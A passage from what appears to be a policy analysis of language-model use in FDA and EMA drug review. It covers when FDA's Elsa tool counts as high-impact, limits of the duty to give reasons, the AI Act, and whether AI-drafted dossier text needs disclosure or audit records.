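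A decision to approve a drug affects safety, so whether an Elsa summary counts as a high-impact use depends on whether it is a principal basis for that decision. FDA can argue that reviewers decide from the evidence and that Elsa only helps them find and condense it. This argument is convincing when a reviewer uses Elsa to find a table and then reads the table, but much less so when a reviewer reads Elsa's summary of adverse events and never opens the listings. The memorandum allows a use to count as high-impact even with human oversight, so a reviewer's signature does not rule that out. Elsa could be high-impact for one task and not for another, which is a good reason to classify its uses separately.

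The memorandum is an instruction within the executive branch, so an applicant normally cannot sue an agency for ignoring it. The applicant can still challenge the agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside a decision that is arbitrary or lacks a reasoned basis. When FDA declines to approve an application, it must tell the company what was deficient. If FDA had relied on a guidance document that Elsa invented, the company would notice that the document does not exist and would have a strong case. EU law also requires institutions to give reasons for their decisions, and EMA gives its reasons in its public assessment reports.

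The duty to give reasons protects applicants from false alarms much better than it protects patients from missed safety signals. A company that receives an unfavourable decision has the motive, the money and the documents to find a mistake in it. If a model's summary omits a safety signal and FDA approves the drug, the company has no reason to complain, and patients cannot find the omission because they do not have the dossier.

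The duty also concerns the reasons an agency gives, which may not show how a reviewer reached them. Since *United States v. Morgan* (1941), American courts have generally refused to question officials about their thought processes without evidence of bad faith. A reviewer could read only Elsa's summary and still write a reasonable justification, and nothing in the decision would show that the reviewer had read only the summary. Courts have not settled whether a summary by a tool such as Elsa belongs in the official record of a decision.

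The third check is the public inventory of AI uses that each federal agency must publish every year. The number of uses FDA reported rose by 148 percent between 2024 and 2025, according to a Bipartisan Policy Center study cited by Bilodeau. The increase may partly reflect better reporting. Outsiders can learn from these inventories that a system exists and what the agency uses it for, but the inventories are not designed to record which applications the system helped to review.

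The EU's AI Act adds little here. Its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, and Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026) concludes that most uses of AI in a medicine's life cycle are not in that class. European assessors' main guidance on language models remains the network's principles for staff.

The duties on the two sides, with the American rules as the example, compare as follows.

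| | Applicant | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Submit true information, certified by an official | Give a reasoned decision supported by the evidence |
| AI rules that apply to safety summaries | None in force for drafting | Testing, monitoring and oversight if the use is high-impact |
| Who can enforce the duty | FDA and prosecutors | Mainly the applicant, through the courts |
| Possible result of a serious error | Refusal, suspended review, or prosecution if wilful | A court returns the decision to FDA |
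| What outsiders learn about the model | Usually nothing | A general entry in an annual inventory |

FDA has the explicit duty to test AI, but only the applicant can face prison for false statements. Neither has to show how often its people miss a model's errors.

### Must anyone disclose that a model wrote a passage?

No general rule requires applicants or FDA to disclose their use of language models. FDA's application form has no question about whether a model drafted the summaries. A reviewer can ask, and a knowingly false answer would be a crime. FDA has no general duty to mark the parts of its published reviews that its language model, Elsa, drafted, or the documents that a reviewer knew only from a summary.

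The EU's AI Act comes closest to a labelling rule for text. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about a matter of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless people have reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The rule does not cover confidential dossiers, because they are not published. It could cover EMA's public assessment reports, but they would be exempt as long as assessors had reviewed the text.

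The best argument for mandatory disclosure is that it would tell a reviewer where to look. A reviewer who knew that a model had chosen which adverse events to discuss could start with the listings and compare them with the summary. A regulator that knew which model the applicant had used could test whether its own model had the same weaknesses. Disclosure would also help after a fault came to light. If a drafting tool turned out to drop the last rows of long tables, for example, FDA could use its records to find and recheck the dossiers the tool had processed, instead of having to ask every applicant.

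Labelling documents "written with AI" would achieve little of this. If 18 of the 20 main documents in a dossier carried the label, checking only those would save a reviewer a tenth of the work, and the two unlabelled documents might get too little scrutiny. Companies would also disagree about what needs a label. One might report a grammar checker, while another might decide that a system like NovoScribe, which assembles approved sentences, did not write anything. If reviewers asked more questions about labelled documents, the more candid company would be at a disadvantage, and both would have a reason to avoid models even for checks that reduce errors.

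Labeling AI-written text could also weaken responsibility if companies came to treat the label as a disclaimer. Purolea offered its AI agent as an explanation for a missing validation study, and FDA rightly gave that explanation no weight. FDA should also give no weight to an AI label as an excuse, even if the label appears on every page of a dossier.

Disclosure by the regulator raises other objections. FDA could reasonably fear that companies would use any mention of Elsa to contest correct decisions, and that reviewers would stop using a helpful search tool to avoid the trouble. Agencies also have good reason to keep internal drafts confidential so that staff can change their minds. But a company whose drug FDA rejects has a fair interest in knowing whether anyone read its main safety study, and patients have at least as strong an interest when FDA approves a drug.

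A short record for each important document would meet most of these objections. An applicant could note which model and version it used, which files the model received, whether the model chose the content or only worded it, and who checked the result against which source. The company would keep the record and hand it over on request, so reviewers would not have to read hundreds of labels. FDA could keep a similar record of the documents Elsa searched and those the reviewer opened, and let auditors sample it without publishing every draft. Software can collect most of this automatically, but it cannot establish that the named checker would have noticed a missing liver injury. An inspector would also need to see how that company's checkers did on drafts with planted errors.
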